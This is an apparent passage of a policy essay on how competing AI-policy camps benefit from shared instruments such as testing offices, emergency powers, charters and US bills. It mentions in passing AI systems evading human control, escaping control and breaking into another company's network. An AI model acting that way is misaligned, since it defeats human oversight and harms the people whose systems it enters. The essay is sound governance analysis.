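Halt advocates and safety advocates gain when the evaluation office publishes worrying results. An idle office hurts them by falsely reassuring the public. Accelerationists and companies benefit from that reassurance, and also from good results, whether reported honestly or selectively. Hawks learn what American and foreign models can do even if officials hide the results from everyone else. Ethics advocates gain nothing as long as the office studies only security.

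A duty to report dangerous AI abilities confidentially to officials helps halt and safety advocates only if the officials read the reports and act. Accelerationists see a small burden with no benefit. Hawks learn which companies have useful systems, and officials could use that knowledge to pressure a company, which would benefit its favoured competitors. The duty does little for ethics advocates, who would gain if companies had to publish reports on discrimination or working conditions.

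Chip tracking helps both halt advocates and safety advocates, even if officials never act on the information, because it keeps it possible to enforce limits later. Hawks get the same benefit and can also catch smugglers. If officials cut off customers they dislike, hawks may gain more control over who builds advanced AI, and favoured companies may get more chips. Tracking offers little to accelerationists, who want more chips in use, and doesn't address any of the ethics camp's main concerns.

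Standards for securing model weights serve almost everyone if developers follow them, because preventing theft protects a company's investment, keeps dangerous models from criminals and preserves a country's lead. Ethics advocates gain little, since a well-guarded model can still discriminate. If officials use security as an excuse to exclude independent testers or ban harmless open models, hawks gain control and companies with closed models face less competition.

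Every camp gains if the government uses an emergency power to stop a disaster that all of them recognise. Hawks also gain when the power goes unused, because a company that fears an order may agree to a request. Halt and safety advocates might value having the power in reserve, but the Pentagon threatened to use such a power against Anthropic for refusing to drop safety limits. If the government punishes one company, competitors it favours may take over the contracts.

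Security hawks gain in 12 of the 15 cases, halt advocates and safety advocates in six each, accelerationists in five, and ethics advocates in one. This partly supports Leicht's answer, but the count doesn't measure how much each group gains. An accelerationist may care more about one idle testing office than a hawk does about several databases. Many of the "abused" entries would also change if a halt advocate were in the White House.

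### What predicts who gains

Four features of an instrument explain most of these judgments.

Discretion favours whoever runs the instrument. Officials who must send the same report every quarter have little to decide, while those who may act in the interest of national security can decide nearly everything. When discretion is wide, a camp should pay more attention to who is likely to run the instrument than to what its founders hoped for.

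**Secrecy** favours people with security clearances and companies that can negotiate in private. It hurts camps that depend on persuading the public, including halt, safety and ethics advocates. It can also hurt hawks outside government, who lose the public warnings about Chinese models that the Office of Senator Ted Budd asked for. Government testing doesn't have to be secret. RUSI contrasts the NSA's classified threshold with the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models are set out in a published law.

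Whom delay helps depends on the default, which is what happens to the next model if officials do nothing. If the company may release it, delay helps accelerationists and companies that want to release quickly. If the company needs permission, delay helps people who want restraint, as well as companies whose models are already approved.

When officials use compulsion, they usually serve one camp at a time, because they can't both stop a training run and let it continue. Several camps can use the same published information for different purposes. But information is much less widely useful when it is secret, and officials can also use it to decide whom to compel.

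These features can favour different ends. A licensing agency with published criteria and little discretion would still favour restraint if it approved models slowly. Under the June 2026 order, release is the default, which should help accelerationists, but the secret threshold and the NSA's discretion should help hawks. Both camps could gain at the expense of safety advocates who want to see the results.

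The four features come partly from cases whose outcomes are already known, so they need testing on new ones. The audits that six companies promised under the September accord are a good test. The companies choose their own auditors, the reports go to their boards, and no law stops a release if the results are bad. The four features therefore suggest that the audits will help the companies more than any of the camps, unless the companies publish the findings.

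## Can the purpose of a shared instrument be protected from later holders?

The founders of a testing office can't choose who will run it in ten years, but they can write a law that limits officials' discretion, requires them to publish results and specifies what happens if they fail to act. Political scientists have studied such protections since the 1980s, mostly in American agencies, and have found that protecting an agency from one threat often exposes it to another.

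### Drift by the agency and drift by the next coalition

An agency may not do what its founders wanted. In 1987, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that rules about how an agency makes decisions can steer it towards what the founding coalition wanted, even if legislators don't watch it closely. They developed this argument in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989).

McCubbins describes in *Abdication or Delegation?* how this works under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency has to announce that it is considering a new policy, take comments from the people affected and explain how the evidence supports its decision. It therefore can't surprise Congress with a finished policy, and opponents have time to complain. Legislators can wait for those complaints instead of monitoring every agency.

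Procedures can also favour particular groups. The law that created the Consumer Product Safety Commission required the agency to hire outsiders to write its rules but didn't provide enough money to pay them, so only groups willing to cover the cost themselves took part. A testing office that had to rely on free tests from outsiders would probably get many of them from AI developers.

Founders need to bind an agency in advance because Congress often can't correct it later. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president agree that a testing office should publish most of its results, and the director then classifies nearly all of them. The House and Senate pass a bill to restore the original bargain, but the president prefers secrecy and vetoes it. McCubbins and colleagues, who leave out veto overrides, show that an agency's change survives as long as at least one of the three prefers it to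 the old policy. Even if all three dislike the change, they have to bargain again from a new starting point and will probably reach a different deal.

Horn and Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that an agency's founders have to worry about the politicians who replace them as well as the agency itself. In *A Race for the Regs*, MacDonald and McGrath (2019) call the agency's departures from its founders' wishes *bureaucratic drift* and a later coalition's departures *coalitional drift*. Protecting against one makes the other more likely. If politicians can dismiss the director of a testing office, she has less freedom to follow her own agenda, but the next president can dismiss her too. A fixed term protects her from the next president, but it also prevents the founders from removing her if she turns out to have an agenda of her own.

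One way to reduce both risks is to finish decisions before power changes hands. MacDonald and McGrath found that Congress was more likely to set deadlines for new regulations when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Agencies also finished regulations faster in those periods, especially when they had a deadline. Biden's officials proposed a reporting requirement for frontier models but left office before making it final.

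The evidence on whether procedures keep agencies loyal to their founders is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla, 1998) examines a reform of the fees Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, pays doctors. During public comment, the agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) reviews this research and cites critics who think procedures work only if founders give clear guidance, design them to last and can rely on courts to enforce them. Camps that have deferred their disagreement about purpose cannot give clear guidance, because they have no common goal for the procedures to protect.

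### Which camps tie their successors' hands

The political scientist Terry Moe argued that a group in power can design whatever agency it likes, but "it does not own what it creates". He expected groups that fear losing power to protect their agencies with detailed rules, professional staff and limits on political oversight. This *insulation* makes an agency clumsier and harder for its creators to control.

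De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, asks which groups would accept that drawback. In his model, two groups compete for power repeatedly. Whoever wins can scrap the other's programme unless the other has insulated it. An insulated programme lasts forever but is worth less each year.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main result. Suppose a programme is worth 1 a year without insulation and 0.6 with it, and each group scraps the other's unprotected programme whenever it wins. A group that holds power 80% of the time averages 0.8 a year without insulation, so it doesn't insulate. Its rival would average only 0.2, so it does. Evenly matched groups would each average 0.5 without insulation, so both insulate, but neither would if insulation reduced a programme's value to 0.4.

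Weak groups are therefore the most likely to insulate their programmes from later holders of power. Their programmes then work less well, which may make the groups look incompetent. Among the AI camps, halt advocates probably have the weakest hold on power, so they have the most reason to want a rigid charter. An accelerationist who expects friendly presidents would rather leave the director free to act.

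De Figueiredo also found that evenly matched groups can do without insulation if each leaves the other's programmes alone for fear of retaliation. But Gersen cites a study in which American state legislators used insulated boards more when they were less sure of staying in power, a finding closer to Moe's view.

Protecting an instrument's purpose by law works much less well in a parliamentary system, because a new majority can repeal the protections along with the policy. A detailed charter for Britain's testing institute would have bound a Labour government only until Labour passed a new one.

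Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that a moderate amount of insulation can serve the majority better than full political control, even though it limits what elected politicians can change. Elected politicians nearly always stand to one side of the majority or the other, so an agency that follows each new president closely will swing from one side of what most voters want to the other. A testing office that kept the same methods under every president might suit the typical voter better than one that was alarmist under one president and reassuring under the next.

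### Lists of permitted uses

A founding law can state what an office is for and forbid everything else. If the director then uses test results to decide which companies get military contracts, a company can ask a court to stop her. Two courts disagreed over Anthropic's supply-chain label, which shows that courts can provide this protection but don't do so reliably.

A list also can't force an unwilling official to act. Gersen points out that agencies sometimes deny having power, though courts and scholars often assume they want more of it. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it couldn't regulate greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration said for years that it had no authority over tobacco. An accelerationist director could similarly read "dangerous capability" so narrowly that no model ever qualified. Founders who fear neglect need to write in duties with deadlines,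 such as testing every frontier model within 30 days of access.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or *sunset clause*, ends a power or an agency unless the legislature votes to keep it. The US Constitution limits military funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force legislators to reconsider the army regularly and give the opposition a chance to warn the public. In the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry noted that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block a law's repeal. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts both arguments. Gerry's argument matters for AI because a president who likes using a power can veto its repeal but not its expiry.

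Sunset clauses have seldom led to outright abolition in Texas, which has kept some of the clearest records. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, Texas followed in 1977, and Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) counted 35 states with such laws by 1982. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 by transferring or merging their work. In 2008, the commission was reviewing more than 150 agencies every 12 years. At that rate it has carried out roughly 500 to 600 reviews, so fewer than one in ten led to outright abolition. Where Texas moved the work elsewhere, the capacity may have survived under a new holder.

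Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in 2006, after an intense debate, it renewed most of the expiring surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act. Security powers may be especially hard to end, because legislators don't want to have voted against one just before an attack.

Counting abolished agencies may miss part of the effect of sunset laws, since an agency can change its behaviour to survive a review. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a study he co-wrote of American states between 1963 and 2022. The study found that laws putting whole agencies up for renewal had the most consistent benefits, though these varied a lot between states. Expiry dates for individual regulations helped only if legislators reviewed the regulations seriously and were willing to let them lapse. Kysar (2011), however, argues in *Lasting Legislation* that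 temporary laws lack their supposed benefits and damage the legislative process.

The main drawback of putting an expiry date on a shared AI instrument is that a camp can end it by doing nothing. A safety advocate who spent years building a testing office could lose it in a budget fight, perhaps months before she needs it. It makes more sense to put an expiry date on the power to delay a release than on the staff who test models. Accelerationists would then get regular chances to end the power they fear, while the testing staff, who would take the longest to replace, would remain.

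### Divided control and publication

Founders can also require two bodies to agree. Under the original design of American workplace safety law, one agency had to identify a hazard before another could regulate it. McCubbins adds that agencies with overlapping jobs compete for money and authority, which gives both a reason to please Congress. If a testing office measured a model's abilities and a separate regulator decided whether to delay it, a holder who wanted to block a rival company's model would need both to cooperate.

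Dividing control between two bodies works poorly if both answer to the same person. McCubbins and colleagues note that the president has an advantage over Congress because he appoints the heads of executive agencies and can dismiss them. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress designed to be independent, has had trouble resisting presidential orders. Divided control also slows a response everyone wants, since either body can block it by not acting.

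Publishing results causes less delay. The alarm system also depends on it, because people cannot complain about findings they have not seen. The American office stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. If a law had required publication, officials would have had to break the law or ask Congress to change it.

Some results would help criminals, so a law can't require officials to publish everything. Winter and Bullock sensibly propose separating public from confidential information, but somebody has to decide which results are safe to reveal, and a hostile director would classify as much as possible. Sending the full results to congressional committees of both parties would make excessive secrecy harder to get away with.

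### Outside evaluators

A president would find it harder to replace the staff of several private testers than to replace a government tester. Several states and members of Congress have proposed *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that would check developers' safety work. Leicht thinks these evaluators could become so much better at testing than the government that officials would struggle to justify doing the work themselves. That would weaken the intelligence agencies' claim that only they have the expertise.

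Winter and Bullock like the idea but point out that the leading proposals for private oversight still need a capable government office to license overseers and revoke the licences of bad ones. Whoever runs that office can put pressure on every overseer. An accelerationist could license lenient evaluators, and a security hawk could require security clearances that most independent researchers don't have. Private evaluators also need access to models and usually funding, which gives developers influence as well.

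Outside evaluation is probably still worth having, because a hostile holder would have to interfere with several organisations, and some of their employees would talk to journalists. It does more to protect knowledge of what models can do than to protect any particular use of that knowledge.

### Whistleblowers

Winter and Bullock describe large gaps in protection for people who warn the government about AI. California protects employees who report a violation of the law. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, also covers warnings about catastrophic risks, but only from employees whose job is to assess or manage them. An engineer who noticed a danger by accident might have no protection if her company had broken no law. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees across the country who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security. Railway workers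 already have a similar right to report hazardous conditions.

These rules would bring a testing office more information, but they wouldn't protect its purpose, because they cover employees who report a company to the government. If the office's director suppresses an evaluator's findings, a right to report them to the director is useless. The evaluator would need a protected way to take them to Congress, even if they are classified. Leicht's proposal to extend protection to people working where AI developers and the military overlap comes closer to this.

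Whistleblowers can reveal misuse but can't stop it, and they need a stated purpose to judge conduct against. If the founding law never said what the office was for, an evaluator can report that the director ignored her results but not that he broke a rule by doing so.

### Consent from Congress

The founders could require Congress to approve any new use of the office. For decades, many American laws let one or both houses veto an agency's decision without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, although McCubbins notes that Congress has kept using them.

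It is safer to require a new law before the office can use test results for a new purpose, because then a president can't make the change alone. If Congress instead has to pass a law to stop the change, the president can veto it. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) similarly describes expiry dates as a tool for legislatures against a dominant executive, because the executive has to ask the legislature for renewal.

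Requiring consent also favours whoever benefits from delay. Congress may take months to approve a new kind of test while developers release several generations of models. And the requirement protects least when a single party controls Congress and the presidency, because that party can approve almost anything.

### Winter and Bullock on misuse

Winter and Bullock accept that officials with new powers may use them too early or unwisely. They argue that deliberately keeping regulators weak is a short-sighted way to prevent this, and that elected politicians (in the United States, Congress and the White House) should supervise regulators instead. They also concede that reporting duties could become burdensome and that loose whistleblower rules could help employees take trade secrets, but they expect careful drafting to reduce both problems.

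Winter and Bullock take the danger of concentrated power more seriously, so they left wider emergency powers off their list. Researchers have long wanted such powers because an AI that escapes control, or a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, might leave a president only hours to act. Winter and Bullock see no complete solution to this dilemma, but as a partial one they suggest that governments use only *law-following* AI systems, which refuse illegal orders. Officials would need tests of how reliably a system refuses, and a law against using systems that fail.

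The reliance on White House oversight is the weakest part of this reply. Oversight addresses bureaucratic drift, in which an overzealous regulator ignores elected leaders, but it offers no protection against coalitional drift when the president leads the new coalition. The White House has already removed one director of the American office, and more oversight would make such changes easier.

White House supervision can still restrain an agency, as when the president's chief of staff pressed for the return of Anthropic's model. But that helps a camp only when it agrees with the president. Ending that supervision entirely would create the unaccountable agency that Winter and Bullock rightly fear. It would be better to let the president set priorities and dismiss a director for misconduct, but have the founding law determine which results the office publishes and what officials may do with them.

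Law-following AI wouldn't solve this problem either. A director who hides alarming results may not be breaking any law, so an AI system that refuses only illegal orders would help him hide them. The founders would have to make a misuse illegal before such a system could refuse to help with it.

### Leicht's ways of spreading authority

Since Leicht expects the government to take more control of AI anyway, he asks how to keep that control out of a few hands. Besides outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers, he proposes:

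- keeping civilian agencies involved, so that Congress can still see what is happening and correct it
- creating an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks into transport accidents and can demand evidence but can't regulate anyone
- passing a modest federal law soon, so that officials think twice before acting on their own.

The investigator is the most promising of these for a coalition of rivals. It would find out what happened in incidents such as an AI system breaking into another company's network, and every camp could use its reports. Since it couldn't stop a release or punish a developer, a hostile holder would gain little beyond the power to write misleading reports. Leicht would go further and give similar powers to private bodies.

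He wants Congress to act quickly because laws written during a crisis often give the executive more power, and he cites the PATRIOT Act as a warning. He admits that a slower bill might be better. Legislators who disagree about ends can agree faster if they leave the purpose vague, but vague laws are easy to redirect. A quick law could avoid some of this risk by covering only investigation and publication, and leaving powers over developers for later.

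Leicht concedes that his proposals would not stop a government determined to take control. He is counting on officials who don't much want responsibility for AI and would welcome an alternative. Many officials do seem to fit that description, but because the proposals rely on reluctance, they offer less protection against an ambitious holder.

### Two charters for one office

Suppose the four backers of a testing office are choosing between two founding laws. Both give it the same staff, computers and budget.

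| | Broad charter | Narrow charter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test advanced AI and protect the national interest | Measure whether models can hack, help make biological or chemical weapons, or evade human control |
| Access to models | Whatever the director requests | 30 days before release |
| Power to delay a release | As long as the director thinks necessary | Up to 30 more days, if a model crosses a published threshold and outside evaluators agree |
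| Results | The director decides what to publish | A public summary within 60 days and a full report to Congress |
| Other uses of the results | Not mentioned | Forbidden without a new law |
| Expiry | None | The power to delay ends after five years |

Under the broad charter, an accelerationist director could publish only favourable results. A security hawk could pass a model's best hacking techniques to the military. A halt advocate could delay every new model indefinitely, and an official with a grudge could delay one company's release until its executives stopped criticising the president. All of them could say they were protecting the national interest.

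The narrow charter makes each of these much harder, though a clever director would find ways around it. The accelerationist could choose easy tests, the hawk could reduce the public summary to a few bland sentences, and the halt advocate could set a very low threshold. But the outside evaluators and members of Congress could point to the full results or a rule.

Suppose the evaluators discover, two days before a model's planned release, that it can imitate bank customers' voices well enough to empty thousands of accounts a day. Under the broad charter, the director can stop the release that afternoon and warn the banks. Under the narrow one, she can't delay the model because voice fraud isn't on the list, and she would need a new law even to give the results to banking regulators. Unless the company agrees to wait, the customers are unprotected because the founders limited her powers for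 fear of what a different director might do.

Which charter is better depends on how likely such surprises are. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an emergency that isn't on the list, and stopping it would prevent 100 units of harm. If there is a 60% chance that the holder would use the broad charter to stop it, that charter prevents 6 units of harm on average. If there is also a 40% chance that the holder is hostile and would do 20 more units of harm under the broad charter than under the narrow one, the broad charter adds 8 units on average. The narrow charter is then better by 2 units, but the broad one would be better if the chance of an unlisted emergency were above about 13%. These numbers are invented, but AI has surprised people often enough that 13% seems quite possible.

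A reserve clause could recover some of what the narrow charter loses. If a panel of outside evaluators agreed, the director could delay a model for 14 days because of an unlisted danger and share the results with any agency that needs them. She couldn't repeat the delay without a new law. Fourteen days would be enough time to warn the banks, and the limit would leave an official with a grudge little room to abuse the power.

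### What the founders would have to argue about

The backers can't write the narrow charter without discussing much of what they had agreed to leave alone, because protecting a purpose requires stating it. An ethics advocate who joins them will ask why discrimination isn't on the list. The halt advocate will want a threshold that leads to a ban, and the accelerationist will want no power to delay. The hawk will object to a rule that keeps useful hacking techniques from the military. The broad charter is easier to pass because it doesn't state a purpose.

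But they don't have to settle everything. People who disagree about what an office should achieve can often agree on things it must never do, such as punish a company for criticising the government. Each backer can support that rule for a different reason, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. They might also agree on publishing a summary of every test, which three of the four would want and the hawk might accept if the most dangerous details stayed secret.

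Bans and publication rules don't settle what should happen after an honest, public and alarming result. If the backers can't agree on a response to even one kind of danger, the charter can stop a later holder from hiding the result or using it against an enemy, but it can't make the holder respond as any of the backers had hoped.

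## Would it be better to settle the ends first, or to build nothing?

The backers of a testing office could argue about its purpose before setting it up. They could also refuse to set it up, or strike an open bargain in which each camp gives something up and gets a written commitment to something it values. Leaving the purpose unsettled is a mistake only if one of these options would turn out better.

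### Agreeing on the ends first

There are good reasons to debate the ends before building anything. Whoever controls an office with no stated purpose gets to choose its purpose, and Stix and Maas warned that a quick agreement can cut off the debate that would have led to a better policy.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that people can settle their ends in advance. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he described the textbook way to make policy, in which an official ranks her values, lists every possible policy and picks the one that serves those values best. Lindblom thought this was impossible for complicated problems. Legislators disagree about values, and even one person can't say in the abstract how much of one value she would give up for another. She finds out by choosing between particular policies. A senator may have no idea how much innovation she would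 give up for safety, but know at once whether she would delay a model's release for two weeks to check if it helps people make a virus.

If people discover their ends this way, they can't judge a policy against ends they agreed on beforehand. Lindblom argued that the only test left is whether people agree on the policy itself. In one of his examples, liberals in Congress wanted to extend old-age insurance to strengthen welfare, and conservatives wanted to extend it to reduce union demands over private pension plans.

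That is a good defence of deferral for old-age insurance, because the law fixed who would receive money and how much. A vote to found a testing office decides much less. Its four backers haven't yet chosen between releasing a dangerous model and holding it back, so by Lindblom's reasoning they don't know whether they agree. They could find out more before the vote if each wrote down how they would respond to a dozen imaginary test results.

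Lindblom also relied on conditions that AI may not meet. He expected governments to move in small steps and correct their mistakes, and he expected most important interests to have someone looking out for them. An uncontrollable AI might leave no chance of correction, and nobody can object to test results they never see. He also admitted that his method could miss good policies that can't be reached in small steps. A halt advocate would say a treaty against superintelligence is one of those.

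In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, tried to get agreement on something closer to a goal. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry.

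These people didn't share a purpose either. The preamble lists fears that range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction, and a signer needed to share only one of them. The statement was therefore another incompletely theorized agreement, about a ban instead of an office. It left open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how to measure public support and who would enforce the ban abroad. Someone who hoped to lift the ban within five years could sign alongside someone who hoped it would last forever. The heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign, so the statement doesn't show whether accelerationists and halt advocates could agree on anything.

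No major government has adopted the prohibition. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty supplies some of the missing detail, but MIRI's Bourgon concedes that the political will isn't there. In 2026, frontier lab employees asked only for the option to buy time, and the White House accord bans nothing. The statement's wording has also become less clear, since it would ban AI in general as the administration uses the terms.

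A public statement may still change opinion over several years. But a coalition that had waited for agreement on the statement's terms before founding a testing office would not have one yet.

### Building nothing

Some libertarians would rather have no special AI institutions. Winter and Bullock cite Adam Thierer, who argues for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards. Fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI, and people can already sue over defective products. The control model gives libertarians another argument against creating an AI office, which is that a hostile president could take it over.

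Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes a more moderate view in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*. He thinks regulation is path dependent, so he wants to be very confident in a prediction before he supports a costly law based on it. He opposed California's SB 1047 because he wasn't sure when AI would make biological and cyber threats worse, or how. But he said publicly that he would change his mind if a model could reflect, catch its own mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI then released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and a year later he supported SB 1047's successor, SB 53.

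This is much better than waiting to see, because others can check whether Ball keeps his word. One of his readers raised a good objection, though. Ball expects AI politics to become coarser and more populist, so by the time he is confident about the right policy, it may be too late to pass it.

#### The state-law moratorium

A 2025 proposal went further than building nothing, because it would have stopped others from building too. A clause in the federal budget bill would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, according to the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says it would have spared laws that apply to everyone but replaced the rest with essentially nothing. The House passed the clause, but the Senate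 removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Its supporters soon tried again, in part by threatening to attach a similar ban to a defence bill, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, although more than 70% of likely voters in a survey that May had wanted both state and federal regulators involved, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026).

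Supporters of a moratorium can use the option-value argument too. If fifty states pass laws that are hard to repeal, Congress may never be able to set a single standard. That risk is a reasonable argument for a short pause while Congress writes one. But the ten-year moratorium would have lasted the whole period in which Winter and Bullock think transformative AI might arrive, and either house of Congress or the president could have blocked an early repeal.

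The ban would also have left Congress without a useful model. California, New York and Illinois later adopted frontier safety laws. Bullock reports that House members drafting federal transparency rules in 2026 copied parts of California's law almost word for word.

#### Laws written in a crisis

The usual objection to building nothing is that a frightened government will build something anyway, in a hurry. The standard example is the USA PATRIOT Act, which George W. Bush signed on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The House had passed the final version the day after it was introduced, and the Senate then passed it by 98 votes to 1.

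One section of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations. The government later persuaded a secret court that this covered the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. The public learned of the programme only in 2013, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the Act had never authorised it, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

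The PATRIOT Act supports part of the objection. Congress gave the executive broad powers in a panic, and officials stretched them in secret. But the United States wasn't short of capacity in 2001. It had the FBI, the NSA and a Justice Department that had wanted some of these powers for years, so the executive had a list ready before Congress had worked out limits. A well-staffed AI office could also have a list ready when the next disaster comes. The Act is therefore a better argument for passing a careful law early than for hiring more officials.

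The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 is closer to the case that Winter and Bullock fear. Bullock writes that the danger apparently caught the government by surprise, and that officials improvised with powers not designed for AI, without giving the company due process. A libertarian who had blocked every AI law would not have prevented this order, because the power behind it already existed. He would also have to campaign to repeal old powers.

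### Bargaining openly

The clearest attempt at a trade came from two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. On 4 June 2026, they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, backed by two more members from each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

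Lori Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sets out what safety advocates would have gained:

- Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, and report safety incidents to federal and state regulators.
- They would also have to hire private auditors, whom the testing office would license.
- The office would get up to $100 million a year and the power to pay technical experts more than normal government salaries.
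- State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on Washington alone.

In return, industry would get *preemption*, meaning federal law would override state law. For three years, states couldn't enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws on matters like civil rights and privacy.

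#### The opponents' case

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Within two weeks, a coalition in Trahan's state that included Common Cause Massachusetts and the Disability Law Center had asked her to reconsider preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading AI safety group, ran advertisements against her.

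Bullock gives the most careful version of the opponents' case. He calls the draft's federal rules the best anyone has proposed, but thinks passing the draft as written would do more harm than good. Nobody knew how many state laws it would override, because no earlier preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He expects courts to look at a law's effects as well as its wording. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because its effect was to regulate slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

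Trahan's office said that laws against child sexual abuse material would survive, but Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce such material, and might override several states' child-safety rules for chatbots. Child-safety groups would then lose laws they cared about in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk. Bullock worries even more about losing the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as AI becomes more dangerous.

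Leicht, in *The Flood*, criticises the safety groups that rejected the draft. He says the advertisements linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and didn't mention what the bill would do for safety. In his account, these groups bet on getting a better deal later and on the alliance that had defeated the moratorium, which stretches from Democratic insiders to right-wing populists. That alliance is good at stopping things, but its members agree on little else, and most would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on frontier safety. Leicht also fears that politicians who care about safety will now avoid proposing anything unusual.

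He concedes that neither bet was unreasonable and that the draft was unlikely to pass anyway. The alliance's own purpose was also unsettled. Its members had agreed to block preemption but not on what should replace it, so the alliance was poorly placed to judge an offer that contained both preemption and a replacement.

Leicht thinks the June draft was worth having, while Bullock thinks that, as written, it was worse than nothing. Suppose the draft was worth 10 to a safety advocate, a better deal next year would be worth 15, and rejecting the draft would bring either the better deal or nothing. She should reject it only if she thinks the chance of the better deal is above two in three. But if Bullock is right, she should reject it even if no better deal ever comes.

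#### The July bill

The opponents got some of what they wanted within seven weeks. On 23 July, the same six members introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, which Jay Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The new bill would override only state rules on the catastrophic risks that it covers. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill in a statement on Capitol Releases. Secure AI Now, in another statement on Capitol Releases, called it imperfect but the strongest federal frontier bill so far.

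This is fairly good evidence that refusing a first offer can help. It doesn't show that the advertisements were responsible, because Public Knowledge had offered from the start to help fix the draft, and Bullock had proposed a similar change.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from Lori Trahan's office, would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor who found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. According to PolicyRisk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable.

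This would give a developer much more protection than the Fable order. The secretary would have to describe the danger, give reasons in writing and state what would end the suspension. But the secretary could decide alone, without the agreement of the official who licenses the auditors. A secretary who favors a halt might see an imminent catastrophe in every large training run, while an accelerationist might never see one. The sponsors bargained openly over who could regulate AI, but they left much of the disagreement about ends to whoever interprets the word "imminent".

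In September, the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and someone will have to reintroduce it.

Starting again would give the people who expected a better deal another chance to get one, but they couldn't dictate the terms, because each side would still need something from the other. A bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto it. He has demanded a single federal standard, and WLF (2026) argues that even with all three branches of the federal government involved, overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise.

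### How the choices compare

The ratings below are rough, and they assume that advocates pursue each approach competently.

| | Speed | Durability | Risk of misuse | Honesty towards supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle ends first | Slowest, and may never finish | High if the camps really agree | Low, because a later holder has a stated purpose to follow | High |
| Bargain openly | Months to draft, perhaps years to pass | Good while each side still gets its share | Moderate, depending on the terms | High, because supporters can see the price |
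| Build nothing | Immediate | Poor after a frightening incident | Low for new powers, but old ones remain | High if advocates admit the risk |
| Defer | Fast | The office may last longer than its purpose | Depends heavily on the later holder | Often poor |

The main advantage of deferring the question of purpose is speed. Britain and the United States both opened testing institutes in 2023, while the Obernolte–Trahan bargain took months to negotiate and still hadn't become law more than three months after its release. A camp that expects a crisis within a year may reasonably care more about speed than about anything else in the table.

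An open bargain can fail if one side's benefits expire before the other's. Under the June draft, preemption would have expired after three years, while the testing office and the audits would have continued. Trahan's office presented the expiry date as a way to keep Congress engaged. But companies that had accepted audits in exchange for preemption would then have had less reason to defend the audits, and might have demanded a new concession.

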